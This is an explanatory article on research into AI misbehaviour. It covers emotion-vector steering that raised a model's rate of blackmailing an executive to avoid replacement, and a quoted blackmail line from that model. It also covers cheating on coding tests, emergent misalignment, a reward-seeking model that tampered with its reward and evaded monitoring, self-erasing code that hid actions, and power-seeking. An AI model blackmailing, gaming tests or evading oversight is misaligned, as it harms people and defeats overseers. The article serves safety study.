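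This shows that the vectors track something, but not that they affect what the model does. For that the researchers used *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model works:

h′ = h + s × v(e),

where h is the original activation and s is the strength of the push. A negative s pushes the model away from the emotion. Since the prompt stays the same, any consistent change in behaviour comes from the push. For example, the researchers offered the model pairs from a list of 64 activities, which included helping someone to defraud elderly people. Steering with a pleasant emotion while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

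### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

The researchers then ran the blackmail scenario on an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5. The "desperate" vector rose when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about his affair, so it represented the executive's desperation, not the model's. It spiked again when the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail, then fell when the model returned to ordinary emails.

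Without steering, this version chose blackmail 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering it towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering it the other way reduced the rate to 0%. The emails and the available plans were the same throughout. When the researchers steered the model strongly away from "calm", one response read "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Steering it away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because nervousness had made it hesitate.

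Desperation had a similar effect on cheating. In one coding task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than was possible without cheating. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered a trick that would work only on the tests, and fell once the trick passed the tests. Across a set of similarly impossible tasks, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

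The model's written reasoning did not reliably show the state behind it. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more, with outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. Someone who judged the assistant by its tone could therefore mistake a threat linked to the "desperate" state for cold calculation.

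A smaller experiment, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, tried the same thing on Gemma 3 12B, an openly available model. The model blackmailed in 67% of unsteered runs, 13% when steered towards calm and 80% when steered towards desperation. With only 15 to 20 runs per condition, the rise to 80% amounts to two or three extra cases and could easily be chance, but the fall to 13% is much less likely to be.

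This experiment also checked whether steering had broken the model, since incoherent output would also reduce blackmail. At twice the strength, calm steering eliminated blackmail while 73% of outputs still made sense. Four random vectors of the same size produced only nonsense, so the calm direction did something more specific than disrupt the model. However, the experiment did not test random vectors at the lower strength, which gave the 13% result.

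### What strong anger did

A moderate push towards "angry" made Sonnet 4.5 blackmail the executive more often. A strong push made it reveal his affair to the whole company, which gave up the model's leverage but still hurt him.

The model appears to have given up its goal in order to do harm, which is what the fourth test for malice is meant to detect. Raising m, the weight on harm in the earlier formula, far enough above zero would produce this change. The behavior also resembles hostile aggression in people.

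But strong steering could have made the model worse at planning without giving it a desire to cause harm. Pushing Gemma twice as hard towards desperation left only 7% of its outputs coherent, and milder damage of the same kind might leave a model unable to work out why a secret is useful. The model could even have revealed the affair as part of a plan, as the two unsteered models that revealed it in Anthropic's 2025 experiments seem to have done.

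An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the angry model a harmless way to stay in service, and also a chance to humiliate the executive that would not affect whether the model was replaced. A model that had only lost its judgement would have no particular reason to humiliate the executive. Until someone runs this test, the result is suggestive evidence that an anger-like state can make a model's harmful acts hostile, and it comes from a model that researchers pushed hard towards anger.

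The "angry" vector became more active, without steering, when a user asked for help keeping young, poorer, high-spending users hooked on a product and the model identified the request as harmful. A decent person might also be angry at such a request, so activity in this vector is not itself a sign of danger.

### Could a model hold a grudge?

Anthropic does not claim that Sonnet 4.5 feels anything. It found that the emotion vectors are mostly *local*: they represent whichever emotion is relevant to what the model is writing or about to write. If Claude writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end. The researchers did not find an emotional state that persisted in the model's neural activity.

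A vendetta has to last, so this is evidence against one way a model could have one. But if the brother's insult is still in the conversation, the model can read it and represent anger again each time it writes to him, as a person might get angry again when rereading an old letter.

Many agents keep written notes between conversations. An agent that wrote "He humiliated me and should not get away with it" would read that line in its next session, and the line could set off the same response again. A note could also lead to harm without anger. If "Find a way to hurt him" were on an agent's to-do list, the agent could act on it calmly. Agents with this kind of memory already exist, since MJ Rathbun could edit the file that set its personality.

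The steering experiments did not test whether an assistant's grudge is stored in its notes, but a simple experiment could. The experimenter would have the brother insult two copies of the assistant. One copy's notes would contain the line "He declined to reply" and the other's "He humiliated me". Weeks later, the experimenter would give both copies an unrelated job, such as booking him a train ticket. If only the second copy treated him badly, and it stopped once the experimenter deleted the line, that would show the grudge was stored in the notes.

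That would make the agent's resentment much easier to remove than a human grudge, provided someone thought to look for it. It would be harder to remove if developers trained a later model on the agent's resentful transcripts, because the tendency might then be spread through that model's internal settings.

### Bad code and broadly bad behaviour

Emotions are only part of what a model learns about characters. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took models trained to be helpful and harmless and trained them a little further on code with security flaws. The models began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, a result known as *emergent misalignment*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, one model suggested taking random expired medicines when a bored user asked for something to do.

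*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code presented as educational, so flawed code alone does not explain it. A teacher who writes a flawed program for a security class is doing their job, but an assistant that slips the flaw into a customer's program is probably not a nice character.

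Owain Evans, who worked on the study, explained the idea in an interview with Qureshi (2026). The extra training teaches the assistant to write bad code. It could produce an assistant that sabotages programs and is otherwise kind and honest, but such characters are rare in the text the model has read. A generally malicious assistant is a more familiar character and fits the new examples just as well. Evans does not consider this a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very narrow habits.

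In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers identify a possible mechanism, a feature inside a model that they named the "toxic persona". Of the features they examined, it was the most effective for steering the original model towards misalignment. The training documents that activated it most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four openly available models. Bad training strengthened features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those connected with safety and the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web pages for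 text that activated these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

This is closer to malice than anything an incomplete objective would produce. The advice about expired medicines hurts the user without benefiting the model. The behaviour also extends beyond talk to actions. Evans described a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on coding tasks, which then tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. Such sabotage would harm the person whose code it was even if only the character were malicious and the model merely predicted what it would do.

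Developers cannot prevent the problem just by removing harmful examples from the training data. Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to identify as him and express his politics, which the training data had never mentioned. In another experiment, the team trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with seafood recipes that contained something poisonous. The model gave sensible advice about making money quickly, but when asked about making money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

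### A model that cheats without becoming a villain

Bad training doesn't always produce a broadly hostile character. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic's researchers trained a large model, "Hacker-Opus", on 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. It learned to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulation, tamper with its own reward and evade monitoring. But the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or sabotage of research, and concluded that it was seeking reward on its current task.

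Astral Codex Ten reports that the model refused to help with a terrorist plot, as an ordinary Claude model would, unless the prompt said that somebody was grading it and the grader was clearly visible. The essay calls this potentially very good news, because the harm stayed within tasks that looked like tests. It suggests the model may have had an innocent explanation for cheating, as with the insecure code written for a class, and so did not need to become a villain.

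The seafood experiment suggests a less reassuring reading. Evans's model was dangerous when the sea came up, as Hacker-Opus was when a grader was involved. An agent's ordinary work often looks like a graded task, with a target to meet and a program that checks the result. An instruction like "Get a reply by midnight" might resemble a graded task closely enough to trigger the dangerous behavior.

Astral Codex Ten also describes a theory by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who divides misbehaviour into reflexes, such as an irritating writing style, and deliberate pursuit of a goal. He thinks reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use but goal-seeking mostly does not. If he is right, an assistant that had learned to snap at people might snap at the brother even when it did no good, but it would be much less likely to wage a long campaign against him.

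### Power for its own sake

In most arguments that an AI would seek power, power is a means to an end, because money and access help with nearly any goal. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that a model might also seek power for its own sake. It could adopt a character who craves control, or reinforcement learning could reward gaining access so often that the model keeps doing it even when it no longer helps.

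Unlike an agent that seeks power only as a means, Taylor's model might attempt a takeover that is bound to fail, because its abilities are uneven. It could be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether that serves a larger plan. It would then do real damage as part of a hopeless plan, possibly sooner than a system clever enough to wait for a good chance. Taylor therefore wants more attention paid to limiting what a model can do, which helps whatever its motive is.

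In a single act, such "intrinsic" drives may look identical to the usual instrumental ones, and the writer gwern, commenting on an earlier argument of this kind, could not see how the two differed. They should differ when the model has no use for more power. After finishing its task, a model with an instrumental drive will leave a spare password alone, while one with an intrinsic drive may take it anyway. Wanting power for its own sake is still not malice, but it makes it less certain that a model will stop once it has what it needs.

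### Is "emotion" the right word?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Claude has even functional emotions. They argue that emotions help people interpret a situation and also reorganise how they respond to it. Fear, for instance, narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They accept that Claude interprets situations in a somewhat similar way. But they think a consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of the concept of fear, because brain studies have not found one consistent pattern for each human emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also concludes that the evidence is about emotion concepts rather than complete emotions.

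Goldenberg and Gross's claim that these representations do not reorganise processing is less well supported. Anthropic mainly measured what the model chose and wrote, which cannot rule out changes in how it produced those outputs. In later tests of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, steering with emotion vectors changed how much the model deliberated before a destructive action. Slower, more careful decisions are one of the changes an emotion is supposed to cause, but this one effect falls well short of the sustained reorganisation that Goldenberg and Gross require.

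That result comes from Anthropic's safety report on the model. Peiris (2026) uses the report in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* to argue for a different explanation. A story about a desperate person is usually also about someone running out of options. A vector extracted from such stories could represent the shortage of options, and the method cannot distinguish this from desperation. On this view, steering towards "desperate" makes the model act as if it were running out of options, and the emotional label only roughly describes that situation.

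Peiris points out that in the Mythos Preview tests, pleasant emotions increased destructive actions and unpleasant ones reduced them, whereas in other tasks desperation rose before cheating. Peiris thinks the emotional account has trouble explaining both findings, but it has less trouble than that because unpleasant emotions can have different effects. A nervous person may hold back where a desperate one takes risks, and Sonnet 4.5 also blackmailed more when it was less "nervous". Peiris also cites a model whose "satisfied" vector rose as it presented an incorrect proof, but this is compatible with the emotional account, since people can also be satisfied with an incorrect proof.

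The objection about stories is much stronger, and Peiris proposes a way to test it. Mythos Preview sometimes concealed what it had done, in one case with code that erased itself. Anthropic's published analysis of these episodes covered features such as "avoiding suspicion", but not emotion vectors. If those vectors do not change while the model conceals its actions, a monitor for desperation will miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

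For predicting harm, the label given to a vector matters less than whether the vector gives useful control. From the label "desperate", a developer would expect more blackmail under a deadline, and some evidence supports that prediction. The label becomes misleading if people infer that the model suffers, that it will still be upset tomorrow, or that an apology will calm it down.

### Three explanations of the same threat

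The possible causes of a harmful act differ in what they predict and in what would prevent it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Goal pursuit | The harm stops when a harmless plan works slightly better, and the model keeps any leverage it needs | Giving harm more weight, forbidding the method, accepting an honest failure |
| Emotion-like state | With the same goal and plans available, harm rises and falls with the internal state, and may continue when it is useless | Removing needless pressure, training steadier responses, watching for spikes |
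| Learned character | Harm appears in unrelated tasks and changes with the assistant's name or the story around it | Training on better characters and the reasons for their choices, testing in many contexts |

Different models may have blackmailed the executive for different reasons. GPT-4.1 did it often when it had a goal to defend and never when it had none, which fits goal pursuit. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 22% to 72% with no change in its goal, so an emotion-like state, or the sense of being cornered that Peiris describes, can affect the result. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail with stories about admirable AIs, as the character explanation would predict.

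More than one of these explanations can apply at once. A model could play a proud programmer, represent that programmer's anger at a rejection, and write an attack because it expects the attack to work. This may be the best guess about MJ Rathbun, but we cannot tell from a single incident which part was necessary.

Experiments can do better by changing one part at a time. Suppose a researcher steers the woman's assistant towards desperation in two situations, one where a threat would get the brother to reply and one where he has already replied. If the assistant threatens him only in the first, desperation, like the invented frustration variable, has probably lowered the weight it gives to harm. If it threatens him in both, it is no longer treating the threat as a means of getting a reply. The researcher could then repeat both runs with a different name and personality for the assistant.

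Some remedies can hide the problem. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions may leave the representations in place and teach it to mask them. The company would rather curate the training text so that models learn from characters who stay composed under pressure, and monitor the vectors for early signs of trouble. Monitoring might give a late warning, though, because in Gemma the coming blackmail was detectable only near the end of the reasoning. According to Qureshi, Evans found that remedies for emergent misalignment can also hide the problem. Adding good examples made the models look almost entirely normal in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour often came back when a prompt resembled the original training.
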